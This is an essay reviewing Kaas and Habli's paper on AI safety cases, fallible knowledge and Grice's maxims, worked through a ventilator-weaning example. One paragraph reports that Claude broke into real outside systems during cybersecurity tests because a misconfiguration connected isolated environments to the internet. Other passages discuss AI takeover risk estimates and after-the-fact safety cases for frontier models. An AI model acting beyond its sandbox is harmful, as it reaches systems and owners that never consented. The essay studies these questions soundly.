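# Marten Kaas and Ibrahim Habli on fallible knowledge and Gricean maxims in AI safety assurance

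## The paper, its authors and the safety case

In many industries, whoever builds or runs a hazardous system has to persuade somebody else that it is safe enough to use. In *Assuring AI safety*, Kaas and Habli (2024) ask what people assert when they say this about an AI system, and how they should communicate it to others. They argue that if a good argument and good evidence support the claim that an AI system is safe, the claim expresses knowledge and not just belief, though the speaker could still be wrong. They also argue that speakers should communicate this knowledge by following the rules of cooperative conversation that the philosopher Paul Grice published in 1975. Anyone can use the same rules to judge how well the speakers have communicated it.

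The paper gives two arguments for the first part. One starts from the reasoning that safety engineers use for any system, and the other starts from features of AI, so a reader who rejects the first argument still has to deal with the second. The remaining pages apply Grice's maxims to a few short invented dialogues. Kaas and Habli report no experiment or interviews, so their proposal depends on the arguments and on how convincing a reader finds the dialogues.

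The paper opens with a story about a hospital clinician, Clara, who examines a diabetic patient with chest pain and fears he is about to have a heart attack. The hospital's new diagnostic system, HIPPOCRATES, predicts that he won't have one in the next three months. Clara, who is exhausted and hardly knows the system yet, recommends a standard treatment and sends him on his way. We never learn whether she was right. Presumably somebody assured the hospital that HIPPOCRATES was safe before it reached the wards. The paper is about what such an assurance amounts to and how much of it should reach someone in Clara's position.

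### The authors

Marten Kaas came to the subject from machine ethics, the study of how to build machines that behave ethically. In *Implementing machine ethics*, a 2022 doctoral thesis at University College Cork, Kaas argued that the best method for this is reinforcement learning, in which a machine learns from feedback on its own actions. Kaas also warned there that people risk moral complacency when they hand considered judgement over to machines. According to a profile by Science of Intelligence, a Berlin research cluster that Kaas later joined, Kaas also worked on transparency and its connection to safety assurance in the Assuring Autonomy International Programme at the University of York. PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, lists Kaas as an author of two 2023 papers that are closer in subject to the present one. The first uses the safety engineer's form of argument to show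 that a use of AI is ethically acceptable, and the second applies this to AI voice agents in healthcare.

Ibrahim Habli is Professor of Safety-Critical Systems at the University of York, where he is also research director of the Centre for Assuring Autonomy and director of a doctoral training centre in safe AI. A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill or injure people, or seriously damage property or the environment. In the university's interview *Professor Ibrahim Habli*, he calls safety an "open loop problem". An engineer can prove certain properties of a system once, but has to keep revising a judgement about its safety because the world in which it operates keeps changing. Kaas and Habli express much the same view in philosophical terms in their 2024 paper.

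Habli also contributed to several of the works the paper draws on, including a review of safety practice across British industries and the research behind its main medical example. The example is therefore based on real engineering, and Kaas and Habli are testing their ideas on familiar material.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, take their version of this definition from a British defence standard and describe what the argument normally has to cover. The developer or operator must show that they have identified the risks, put suitable controls in place, and have a way to check whether the controls still work once the system is running. Independent assessors then examine and challenge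 the argument.

The conclusion of the argument is the safety claim that the system is acceptably safe to operate in its stated context. Evidence is the material that an assessor can inspect, such as test results or a hazard analysis. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. It is easy to leave out, because a thick folder of test results can look like a safety case without containing any reasoning. Sujan and colleagues found that some people in the car industry treated the safety case as little more than a store for documents that the development process had produced anyway. The context is the setting in which the claim is supposed to hold. A system that is acceptably safe in a hospital whose staff know how to use it may not be acceptably safe in another.

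Engineers often draw a safety case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation. The main claim goes in a box at the top, and the boxes beneath it break that claim into smaller ones until each rests on an item of evidence. Other symbols show the strategy behind each step and the context and assumptions it depends on.

Developers have to argue that their systems are safe because, under the newer approach to regulation, the regulator sets a goal and leaves the company to show, in whatever way suits its technology, that it has met the goal. Under an older approach, the regulator wrote specific technical requirements and a company claimed safety by meeting them. Critics complained that companies could meet every requirement without understanding the risks of their own plant, and that regulators could not write rules as fast as engineers changed the designs.

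In Britain, accidents did much to bring the change about. A fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959, which Parliament revised in 1965, and so to a licensing scheme that required nuclear operators to produce a safety case. Offshore oil followed after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, held that the main function of a safety case was to assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic and thorough, and that satisfying the regulator should be only a secondary function.

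The railways had their own disasters, a fire at King's Cross underground station in 1987 and a train collision near Clapham Junction in 1988, but Sujan and colleagues also give a good deal of weight to privatisation. Once separate companies ran the trains and the track, safety depended on cooperation between organisations under separate management. After the Railways (Safety Case) Regulations of 1994, the company in charge of the infrastructure reviewed and approved the train companies' safety cases. The safety case was already a means of communication between parties who knew different things, which is the function that most interests Kaas and Habli.

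Machine learning gives regulators a further reason to doubt that fixed rules are enough. Checking a system against a rule requires some statement of what the system ought to do. Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* that a system that learns from data often has no clear specification of this kind, and that people cannot readily inspect the model it has learnt. These problems also make a safety case harder to write, but the writer can at least admit them in the safety case and argue about how much they matter.

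There is little evidence that safety cases have prevented accidents. Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them. Industries adopted safety cases because it seemed plainly better to write the reasoning down than to leave it implicit. Civil aviation has an extremely low accident rate, although aircraft certification does not require safety cases. A review of the British rules on major chemical hazards found no direct evidence that the rules had reduced the risk of accidents, and the official inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft criticised the way its safety case had come about. A study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand suggested that the sector still accepted safety cases as the most effective approach available, despite faults in how companies carried them out, but this is evidence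 of the sector's opinion more than of any effect on accidents.

None of this shows that safety cases fail. Their effect would be very hard to isolate from everything else that changed in the same years, as Sujan and colleagues say of the railways. But Kaas and Habli expect a lot of the safety case, since on their account it is what turns a belief about safety into knowledge. Although the history explains why industries trust safety cases, it does not establish that people who write them are more often right.

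### Safety, risk and what counts as acceptable

In *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, Habli (2025) defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Freedom from all harm would be an unrealistic standard for a complex technology, and nobody in the field uses it. Kaas and Habli therefore treat "safe", "safe enough" and "acceptably safe" as synonyms. They also exclude deliberate, malicious harm, which they class as a security problem, although engineers need to consider safety and security together.

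Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be. Engineers often write this as a product:

risk = likelihood of harm × severity of harm

The formula looks more objective than it is. Suppose one fault in a medical device bruises one patient in a hundred, and another kills one in a million. The bruise is ten thousand times as likely, so which risk is greater depends on whether a death is more than ten thousand times as bad as a bruise, and no measurement will settle that. Habli makes the general point when he calls risk a social construct, which also depends on uncertainties engineers find hard to quantify, such as how people will actually use a system.

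Habli insists on asking to whom a risk is acceptable, and given what else. British practice offers a partial answer, which dates from a 1949 court case against the National Coal Board over the death of an employee. Operators must reduce a risk unless the sacrifice in money or effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Sujan and colleagues explain that, in practice, this divides risks into three regions. Some risks are so great that nobody may run the system, and some are so small that nobody need reduce them further. Society tolerates the risks in between only if reducing them further is impracticable or would cost far too much. Critics object on ethical grounds that this accepts some accidents that more money would have prevented.

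### The ventilator example

After the opening story, Kaas and Habli switch from HIPPOCRATES to a system that predicts when a patient in intensive care is ready to come off a mechanical ventilator. The ventilator breathes for the patient through a tube in the windpipe, and removing this tube is called extubation.

In *Prediction of Weaning from Mechanical Ventilation using Convolutional Neural Networks*, Jia, Kaul and colleagues (2021) describe the harms of taking a patient off a ventilator too late or too early. A patient who stays on too long may suffer injury to the airway, pneumonia or delirium, and is more likely to die. If staff remove the tube too early, the patient may be unable to breathe unaided, and staff then have to put it back within two or three days. Studies have found that this happens to as many as a quarter of patients. Reinserting the tube causes severe discomfort and a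 longer stay in intensive care, and can also raise the death rate. The example suits a paper about safety because the system has no safe default. A railway signalling system can usually stop the train if there is doubt, but a system that always advised keeping patients on the ventilator would also harm them.

Jia and colleagues, including Habli, had built a working prototype of such a system, a neural network that uses 25 facts about a patient, such as age, heart rate and the ventilator's settings, to predict whether the patient will be ready for extubation within the next hour. A positive prediction is meant to prompt the clinician to test whether the patient can breathe alone, so the clinician still makes the decision. The data came from a single hospital in Boston. On these data, the network was right 86 per cent of the time. It also scored 0.94 on a standard measure of how well a model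 tells two groups apart, which means it ranks a randomly chosen ready case above a randomly chosen unready one about 94 per cent of the time.

These figures are respectable for a prototype, but they are not enough for a safety case. The researchers began with 8,860 admissions and ended with 2,299, mostly because of gaps in the records. They also removed 249 patients whose extubation had failed, because the timing in those cases might have been a bad example to learn from. That is a sensible way to choose training data, but the 231 admissions in the test set came from the same filtered group. The test therefore cannot show how the network would have done with patients whose extubation failed, and a safety case would have to cover them.

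Accuracy is only one part of the argument that Kaas and Habli imagine. The developers in their example would also argue that the system does not overwhelm clinicians with notifications, and that it fits into the hospital's existing routine without undue disruption. Tests on old records could not supply the evidence for either claim, so somebody would have to watch the system in use.

In the paper, four parties have a stake in this argument: the developer who built the system, the clinician who uses it, the patient whose treatment it affects, and an official from the regulator. The clinician wants to know what the system's predictions depend on, and the official asks whether they might be biased against some groups of patients. The developer can answer both directly but may never speak to the patient, so the clinician has to explain to the patient why a system someone else built is safe to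 rely on.

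## Why a safety claim is knowledge that could be wrong

Kaas and Habli argue that a safety claim describes something, so it can be true or false. If the claim is true and a good safety case supports it, the person who makes it knows it. This knowledge is fallible because a safety case is an informal argument, and for AI it would be fallible anyway. Their conclusion that a safety claim is fallible knowledge is easier to defend than some of their reasons for it.

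### Describing and evaluating

Kaas and Habli argue that we can separate the description in a safety claim from the recommendation. Calling the ventilator system acceptably safe can sound like a recommendation, just as people say that lifts are safe to get a nervous friend into one. In Kaas and Habli's lift example, an engineer might call a lift safe enough because its steel cables are a hundred times as strong as the lift and any load require. Anyone with the right equipment can check that. Somebody who objects that the cables ought to be a thousand times as strong, or that engineers ought to test them differently, is making a value judgement about the requirement. On Kaas and Habli's view, people make the value judgements when they decide what will count as safe enough, and whoever later says that the lift is safe is only reporting that it meets the requirement.

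The example works because somebody has already turned the requirement into a number. Requirements for a hospital system are often vaguer. The developers of the ventilator system argue, among other things, that it does not unduly disrupt the hospital's routine. While making the safety claim, they have to weigh any disruption against the benefits to decide whether it is undue. The British rule on reducing risk requires the same kind of judgment. An operator who claims to comply is claiming that the cost of any further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to what it achieved, and no regulator has settled that in advance for each plant.

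Kaas and Habli concede part of this in a footnote. Values influence which evidence people gather and how they interpret it, so two people may disagree about whether the same evidence meets the threshold. They answer that the factual and evaluative sides can still be separated in concept, even if this is hard in practice. That is true, but people make safety claims in practice, and the footnote is hard to reconcile with the statement that the value judgements are over by then. Habli went further in 2025. He called risk a social construct and treated its acceptability as a social matter that affected people should help to decide, although he still allowed that risk has a measurable side. On that view, "the risk is below the threshold" is a less purely physical statement than a claim about a cable's strength.

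People also disagree about which harms the word "safety" covers. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, trace how its meaning in AI has widened to include systemic injustice, existential risk, and less severe harms to mental wellbeing. A developer who counts only physical injury and a patients' group that also counts discrimination could agree on every fact about a system and still disagree about whether it is safe.

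A safety claim can still be knowledge despite these objections. A claim must be capable of being true for somebody to know it, but it can be true even if applying its terms takes judgement, as with "The patient is seriously ill." Kaas and Habli could therefore drop the idea that all the value judgements come first, though they would then have to accept that a reviewer can challenge a safety claim on its values as well as its facts.

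### Justified, true and reliable

Under a long-standing analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. In 1963 the philosopher Edmund Gettier showed that someone can meet these conditions by luck. For example, an engineer might mistake another device's test report for the right one and conclude that the device being assessed is safe, which it happens to be.

Kaas and Habli respond with process reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified when the process that produced it reliably yields true beliefs. Their example of such a process is reading and understanding the results of safety tests. They say only that this mitigates the problem of luck. They are right to be cautious, because reading test reports is usually a good way to reach the truth, so the belief of the engineer with the wrong report might still count as justified. They leave the rest of the Gettier debate outside their paper,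 which seems reasonable because a justified but false belief is more dangerous in a hospital than one that is true by luck.

But nobody can know something false, and Kaas and Habli sometimes write as if knowledge could turn out to be false. If the ventilator system turns out to harm patients at an unacceptable rate, its developers never knew that it was safe, however good their safety case was. The coherent version of Kaas and Habli's view is that the justification for knowledge leaves room for error.

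Suppose a regulator receives equally good safety cases for two systems, one of which has a fault that nobody can yet detect. One developer knows its system is safe and the other is mistaken, but the regulator can't tell which is which because it can examine only their justifications. Calling a claim knowledge gives the regulator nothing to check beyond what is already in the safety case. Kaas and Habli acknowledge this and say several times that they are assuming the claim is true, but a regulator can't make that assumption.

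Reliabilism also raises the question of how often safety cases reach the right answer. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) report critics' complaint that robust evidence for safety cases as a regulatory approach is lacking. They themselves say that industries adopt safety cases because the method looks sensible (its "face validity") rather than because of conclusive evidence that it is useful. Sujan and colleagues found much the same nine years earlier.

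A reliabilist can reply that knowledge requires a reliable process, but that nobody has to have shown that it is reliable. Safety engineers may therefore know a great deal about the safety of their systems even if no study has confirmed that their methods work. But they couldn't demonstrate that they knew it, which is a problem because a safety case is meant to convince somebody else.

Even a record of mostly correct approvals could mislead. If 99 systems in 100 are acceptably safe, a committee that approves every safety case unread will be right 99 per cent of the time. We would want to know whether its process would have given a different answer for the unsafe system. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that merely rubber-stamp a conclusion. Two documents may look alike even if one came from years of searching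 for hazards and the other from a few weeks of form-filling, so a reviewer can't judge the reliability of the process from the document alone.

It also matters which process the record belongs to. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have started to adopt safety cases, and supporters of the idea point to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues argue that this reasoning fails if the methods are very different, and they find large differences. Engineers in those industries start the safety case when development begins and maintain it until the system goes out of service. We trust an aircraft because of the decisions engineers made throughout its design, and a lack of crashes during testing is only part of the evidence. Safety cases for frontier AI have mostly argued, after the model was built, that tests found no dangerous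 behaviour. This point about engineering also matters for reliabilism, because an AI company can't claim any record the older industries have built up for a different procedure with the same name.

### Informal argument and uncertain premises

Kaas and Habli explain why safety claims can be wrong by looking at the type of argument behind them. In a formal argument, such as a proof in logic, the conclusion must be true if the premises are true and the reasoning has no mistakes. Formal notation also removes ambiguity. They point out that a sentence like "A, and B, or C" has two possible meanings until somebody adds brackets. An informal argument uses ordinary language, which lets far more people follow and question it, but it usually shows only that its conclusion is likely.

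Kaas and Habli take their account of informal argument from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose ideas have influenced safety engineers. Toulmin thought that dividing practical arguments into premises and conclusions was too crude, so he distinguished several kinds of statement by their function. Suppose a developer says that the ventilator system is safe to deploy because it scored 0.94 in its tests. In Toulmin's terms, "safe to deploy" is the claim and the score is the data. The warrant is whatever justifies inferring the claim from the score. Two developers on the same project may leave the warrant unstated when talking to each other, but a clinician would need to be told what the score measures and how it relates to safety.

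The developers would also benefit from spelling this out. The score measures only how well the network ranks patients, and a network that ranks them well can still classify too many of them as ready too soon. Inferring safety from the score therefore needs much more support than the developers' sentence provides.

Toulmin also allowed for conditions of rebuttal, circumstances in which the claim would no longer hold. The ventilator system may be acceptably safe only in a particular hospital with trained clinicians, so moving it elsewhere could undermine the claim. Kaas and Habli see this openness to challenge as an advantage because they want people to keep re-examining safety claims.

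Informality probably isn't what makes the claims fallible, though. If engineers rewrote the whole ventilator safety case as a valid proof, it would still need premises about the world, for instance that future patients will resemble those in the test data and that clinicians will use the system as its designers intended. The proof would remove errors of reasoning, but it would guarantee its conclusion only if these premises were true, and logic can't establish that they are. Kaas and Habli come close to this point when they complain that formal arguments are cut off from the messy world and rarely have agreed starting points, but they still trace the fallibility to the type of argument.

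Sensible people can get such an assumption wrong. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an assessment of cybersecurity tests in which Claude had broken into real outside systems. This happened because a misconfiguration had connected supposedly isolated test environments to the internet. Anthropic had already stated in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that neither it nor the partner that built the tests had known about the misconfiguration.

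If safety claims are fallible mainly because their premises could be wrong, nobody can avoid Kaas and Habli's conclusion by switching to formal proof. The conclusion would also be less specific to safety claims, because almost everything we know about the physical world is fallible for the same reason.

### What AI adds

Kaas and Habli offer a separate argument about AI to readers who still think a safety case could in principle deliver infallible knowledge. They begin with the gap between what developers want a system to do and what it actually does, which Kaas and Habli call the under-specificity of its function. Developers often choose a learning algorithm because it works well enough, without fully understanding it.

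The ventilator system is also opaque. A clinician can see that it takes in a patient's level of sedation and mode of ventilation and recommends extubation, but may have little idea why. Even people who can inspect every connection in the network, including its designers, may not understand how it reaches its outputs.

Many AI systems are also general-purpose, so their developers do not know where people will use them. A system that phones patients after cataract surgery could have almost any other routine clinical conversation. Kaas and Habli think that describing one use in detail shows only that someone has dealt with certain risks.

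Finally, companies can copy the same system into many places. A system trained on patients at a London hospital might systematically misclassify patients in Tokyo. The problem grows with foundation models. A few large organisations train these models on broad data and many others adapt them, so a fault in the original can carry over into every product built on it. Habli adds that the organisations adapting such a model often can't estimate the likelihood of harm because they lack sufficient access to the model and its training data.

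All of this makes AI harder to assess, but it doesn't show that AI is different in kind from other complex technology. Any possibility of error, however remote, rules out infallible knowledge, so nobody has infallible knowledge that a lift cable is safe. Kaas and Habli say that their argument works even if the consequences of AI differ from those of other technologies only in degree. They are right, but only because knowledge about the other technologies was fallible too.

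Aviation engineers already know the problem of the shared fault as common-mode failure. Chen (2025), in *Detangling Safety Knowledge with Contextualism*, a NASA memorandum, describes an aircraft with three computers that back each other up. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing all three is the product of the separate chances:

P(all three fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails) × P(third fails)

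If each of an aircraft's three computers has a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion. But if they run the same operating system and a bug in it stops all three together, the chance rises to one in a thousand. Engineers can install different software on each computer, but then they have to check how each program interacts with the rest of the aircraft. A shared foundation model could cause this kind of common-mode failure on a larger scale, across products from companies that may not know they use the same model.

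Some safety engineers also treat the difference as one of degree. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) write that engineers need to close gaps before AI-based systems reach integrity comparable to that of conventional ones. They think extending existing methods may partly close these gaps.

Under-specificity is probably the best candidate for a difference in kind. If nobody can say what the system should do in each case, the safety claim may be incomplete, and more evidence won't complete it. But developers can often write a requirement about outcomes, such as a limit on how often the system wrongly calls a patient ready. They then have a definite claim to justify, though their justification is weaker than they would like.

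The same features also count against fallible knowledge. Kaas and Habli admit that even fallible knowledge of a system's safety is difficult to establish when so many people depend on that system. If opacity and unfamiliar settings weaken the justification enough, the developer only believes the system is safe and does not know it, even fallibly. The paper does not say how weak the justification must be for this to happen.

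### Certainty from severity

Kaas and Habli make an exception for people who assume that harm from AI is all but certain or would be severe enough. They say these people can have infallible knowledge about the safety of AI in a trivial sense. They think those who worry about existential risk make the assumption about severity. According to Kaas and Habli, these people admit that superintelligent AI with a disastrous goal is extremely unlikely at present, but believe that extinction would be so bad that we must act now, and that failing to act will certainly lead to it.

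A more severe outcome means a greater risk, but severity doesn't make the outcome more likely. Someone who argues from the severity of extinction is saying that a small chance of it justifies precautions. People make the same argument about nuclear reactors without claiming to be certain of a meltdown.

The description also doesn't fit everyone who worries about extinction or an AI takeover. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who helped develop a standard way of training language models on human ratings, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, according to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026). In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk over the next year nearer to 10 per cent than 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks,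 called a 10 per cent risk of human extinction a "not unreasonable estimate", as reported in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026). These are personal judgements that could be badly wrong, but both men are arguing from probability and neither claims certainty.

### Knowledge by whose standard?

Kaas and Habli assume that "know" sets the same standard whoever uses it. Chen disagrees, using a story about buying a car. John reads respected reviewers, takes test drives, looks up the crash-test statistics and buys a clunky but reliable model. He tells his friends that at least he knows it is safe. Jeanine, a safety engineer who designed part of the car's safety system, says that he doesn't know this, because he doesn't understand how the system works. She adds that she doesn't know it either, because she doesn't fully understand how the part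 she designed fits with the rest of the car.

John and Jeanine both sound reasonable, and Chen's theory allows both to be right. It is a version of epistemic contextualism, which holds that the meaning of "know" depends partly on the speaker's situation. Chen compares "know" to "flat". A driver who calls a highway flat is right by the standard for roads, even if a physicist points out that it isn't flat by the standard for laboratory optics. With knowledge, the standard is the range of possible errors that the speaker has to rule out. John has ruled out the ordinary ones, such as a bad crash-test record. Jeanine's job is to think about less likely failures, so she has many more to rule out and hasn't finished.

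Chen rejects the perhaps more natural view that whether a person knows something depends on that person's own situation, because John would then know that the car is safe while the engineer who helped to design it would not.

A critic could say that on Chen's theory John and Jeanine are just talking past each other. Chen replies that they may also disagree about which standard to use. Jeanine's is more cautious, but John's may be more practical if meeting hers would be too expensive for a small reduction in risk. Under regulation, a company and its regulator can settle this by agreeing on which possible failures the company must rule out. Regulation also helps John, since a car that has passed the official tests is free of many faults he couldn't have checked for. But he needs a roughly accurate idea of what those tests cover, or they will give him false confidence.

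Chen's account explains Jeanine's case better. For Kaas and Habli, the mere possibility of a hidden fault is no reason to deny that you know something, so they would have to say that Jeanine is too modest or that her justification is too weak. On their account, John might even have a better claim to knowledge than she does, if crash-test statistics are a reliable guide. Chen can also explain why a clinician and a regulator might each want the developer of the ventilator system to rule out different failures before agreeing that anyone knows the system is safe.

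Kaas and Habli's argument is stronger for John's friends, who tend to buy from the nearest dealer and be swayed by a limited-edition colour. If they also claimed to know their cars were safe, Chen would need a principled way to decide which possible faults they were entitled to ignore. Reliabilism rules out their claim directly, because choosing a car by its colour is a poor way to find out whether it is safe, whatever standard the buyer has in mind. The same test applies to the developer, the clinician and the regulator, but applying it to a safety case would require evidence of reliability that is still missing.

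## Grice's maxims as a test of how safety is communicated

Most people who rely on a safety claim will never read the safety case behind it, so Kaas and Habli consider what developers, clinicians, patients and regulators tell each other in conversation. They apply Grice's maxims, which he developed for a different purpose, to these conversations.

### What Grice proposed

In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) observed that people in a conversation normally share some purpose, however vague, which makes some remarks unsuitable. Under his Cooperative Principle, each contribution should be "such as is required, at the stage at which it occurs", by the purpose or direction the participants accept. He then grouped more specific rules, called maxims, under four headings.

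| Heading | General rule | Specific rules |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | – | Give as much information as the conversation requires. Don't give more than it requires. |
| Quality | Try to say what is true. | Don't say what you believe is false. Don't say anything without adequate evidence. |
| Relation | Be relevant. | – |
| Manner | Be clear. | Avoid obscure expressions. Avoid ambiguity. Be brief. Be orderly. |

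Grice wanted to explain implicature, which is what a speaker conveys without saying it. In an example from Davies (2000), one person asks whether there is another pint of milk, and a second replies that they are going to the supermarket in five minutes. The reply doesn't mention milk, but the first person assumes it is relevant and so works out that the milk has run out and that the second will buy some.

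A speaker can also break a maxim openly, so that the listener looks for a reason. Grice imagines a tutor writing a reference for a philosophy job who says only that the student has excellent English and attends regularly. The tutor must know more, and must know that the reader wants more, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy.

Grice hoped to show that following the maxims is reasonable as well as common, but he wasn't sure he could. Kaas and Habli go further by using the maxims to judge conversations. Rules that explain how listeners interpret remarks may not be suitable for judging those remarks, so the case for this approach depends heavily on how well it works in Kaas and Habli's invented dialogues.

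### Putting relevance first

Kaas and Habli think a good exchange is above all relevant, meaning that the speaker suits it to the listener's background. It should also balance the quantity of information against its quality. Manner comes last, and the dialogues hardly test it because all the speakers are clear.

Kaas and Habli give the most weight to relevance, but Grice had different priorities. He thought it worse to say something you believe to be false than to be long-winded, and he wondered whether the rule against falsehood belonged on the list of maxims at all, since the others might apply only once a speaker had met it. Relevance was the maxim he explained least, and he found it "exceedingly difficult" to say what kinds of relevance there are and how they shift during a conversation.

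Tying relevance to the listener's background helps, but relevance also depends on the decision the listener has to make. A clinician deciding whether a hospital should buy the ventilator system needs different information from one deciding whether to remove a tube tonight, even if both have the same training.

Kaas and Habli can treat truth as secondary because they assume throughout that the safety claim is true and justified. But a speaker can defend a true claim with remarks that are false or go beyond the evidence, and speakers in their own examples do this.

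### The clinician asks the developer

In the first dialogue, a clinician asks which patient features the system uses to decide whether someone is ready to come off the ventilator. The developer replies that it mainly uses features clinicians would expect, such as the level of sedation and the mode of ventilation. Kaas and Habli judge this information sufficient in both quantity and quality. They warn that adding more could make the answer less relevant.

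The developer could add that the system does not use age, gender or ethnicity. But in the third dialogue the developer tells a regulator that these features are inputs, and Jia and colleagues include all three among the 25 inputs to the real prototype. The added sentence would therefore be false, or at best a misleading way to say that the features have little influence. Kaas and Habli discuss it under the maxim of quantity but miss that it also raises a problem under the maxim of quality.

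The developer could also say that the features are important on average across the dataset and may not explain a particular decision. Kaas and Habli think this would make the exchange less relevant, but for a clinician treating a patient it is probably more relevant than the original answer.

Jia and colleagues examined the network's predictions for individual patients as well as its overall behaviour. For one patient, a 78-year-old woman, the output was 0.93, a strong prediction that she would stay on the ventilator. They calculated that it would fall to 0.17, a prediction that she was ready to come off, if she passed a breathing test, needed less oxygen, became more alert and changed in a few other ways. A clinician could do more with this information than with a list of features that matter on average.

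### The patient asks the clinician

In the second dialogue, a patient asks how the clinician can be sure that the system will make the right prediction. The clinician says that such procedures always carry risks, that the machine only assists, and that its predictions are consistent with the clinician's own judgement. The clinician adds, "I am confident it will correctly predict when you will be ready". Kaas and Habli judge that this answer satisfies all four maxims, provided the patient has no medical or technical background. A patient who was a doctor or a software engineer might want more detail.

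The main problem is not the patient's background but the final sentence, which makes a prediction about one person that the evidence doesn't support. When the prototype called patients ready in its tests, it was right 82 per cent of the time. A clinician with those figures could expect the system to be right about this patient, but should also expect it to be wrong about others like them. The patient can't tell from the word "confident" how much doubt remains.

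It is also odd to reassure someone that the machine agrees with the clinician. A system that always agreed would add little, and in Kaas and Habli's opening story HIPPOCRATES and Clara disagree. The clinician could have said instead that staff can test whether the patient can breathe alone before they remove the tube. That is a better reason because it tells the patient what happens if the system is wrong, and someone with no technical knowledge could follow it.

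### The regulator asks the developer

The regulator in the third dialogue asks why ethnicity, gender and age are inputs, and whether they will bias the predictions. The developer answers that they were in the training data and the team left them in. According to the team's analysis, their importance is near zero, so they probably have a negligible effect. The regulator asks whether a system without these inputs performs differently. The developer admits the team hasn't trained one, but has reason to believe that removing the inputs wouldn't reduce the risk of bias.

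Kaas and Habli approve of both answers. They praise the developer's honesty in the second, and think a longer explanation would have lowered the standard of the exchange unless the regulator had asked for it. They also explain that removing the inputs might not help, because a patient's other features can carry the same information.

This explanation undermines the developer's first answer, because an importance near zero for ethnicity doesn't show that the predictions are unbiased. If the other inputs reveal a patient's ethnicity, the network can treat ethnic groups differently while giving almost no weight to ethnicity itself.

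The average can also hide large effects on individuals. In Jia and colleagues' analysis, a positive score means a feature pushed the prediction towards keeping the patient on the ventilator, and a negative score means the opposite. If age moved the prediction up by 0.2 for half the patients and down by 0.2 for the rest, its average importance would be zero even though it affected every patient's prediction.

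Their method can also miss a feature's influence. It compares each patient with a reference case that has the lowest value of every feature, so any feature at its lowest value scores zero. If the developers had coded one gender as 0 and the other as 1, every patient coded 0 would score zero for gender, however much it affected the network's output.

To answer the regulator's question, the developer would have to compare the system's error rates across groups. The reply in the dialogue passes Kaas and Habli's test of relevance because it is on topic and suits a technically minded listener, but a regulator who understood the method would not accept it.

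### What a score of 0.94 leaves out

A developer who calls the system safe to deploy because it scored 0.94 should explain to the clinician what that figure means. Kaas and Habli present it as a measure of accuracy, but it is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC-ROC). The prototype's accuracy in the ordinary sense was 86 per cent.

The network gives each patient a number, and a threshold turns that number into "ready" or "not ready". A more lenient threshold identifies more of the patients who are ready, but also wrongly flags more of those who aren't. The curve plots these two rates against each other at every threshold. The area under it is 0.5 for a system that guesses at random and 1 for a perfect one.

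Because the score covers every threshold, a clinician can't use it to work out how often the system will be wrong at the threshold the hospital uses. In an invented example, a hospital has 1,000 patients on ventilators, 800 of whom are ready to come off. The system flags 90 per cent of the ready patients and 15 per cent of the unready ones. It therefore makes 720 correct flags and 30 wrong ones, so 4 per cent of its flags are wrong. If only 200 of the patients are ready, the same system makes 180 correct flags and 120 wrong ones, so 40 per cent are wrong.

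| | 800 ready, 200 not | 200 ready, 800 not |
|---|---|---|
| Ready patients flagged (90%) | 720 | 180 |
| Unready patients flagged (15%) | 30 | 120 |
| All flags | 750 | 300 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 4% | 40% |

The area under the curve could be the same in both cases, because the curve deals with ready and unready patients separately. The second case may be closer to real use, because the prototype makes a new prediction every hour and a patient may spend days on the ventilator before being ready.

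Suppose the developer has tested the system in the first hospital and is talking to a clinician there. Under quality, the developer can give the 4 per cent figure for that hospital but has no evidence for the same figure elsewhere. Under quantity, the clinician also needs to hear about the 80 ready patients the system missed, who might stay on the ventilator too long. Under relation, the share of flags that are wrong is more relevant than the score of 0.94, because the clinician will be deciding what to do about a flagged patient. Under manner, "30 of the 750 flagged patients were not ready" is clearer than "the false positive rate is 15 per cent", which a clinician could easily take to mean that 15 per cent of the flags are wrong.

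The patient needs less of this. The clinician could say that the system is usually but not always right when it flags someone, so staff will test the patient's breathing first. If the patient asks how often it is wrong, "about 4 times in 100" is true and easy to understand.

The maxims are useful here, but they couldn't by themselves show that the score of 0.94 left out the proportion of ready patients. Somebody had to know already that this proportion matters.

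### Is persuasion the right aim?

Kaas and Habli say the purpose of these exchanges is to persuade the listener that the system is safe, and that the best ones do so most efficiently. By that standard, the clinician's confident reply might be better than a more honest one, since a patient who hears about errors may take longer to persuade.

The aim suits the regulator even less, because a regulator has to decide whether to accept the claim, while the developer wants approval. In *Language Models in Dialogue*, Miehling, Nagireddy and colleagues (2024) note that some critics doubt whether Grice's maxims apply to "unequal encounters", where the participants' goals may conflict.

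Grice would answer that people need to share only an immediate aim. Two people can cooperate to mend a car even if each plans to drive off in it and leave the other stranded. A developer and a regulator can similarly both want to establish what the tests found. Grice also thought his maxims needed to be extended to cover attempts to influence people, so his theory doesn't exclude persuasion.

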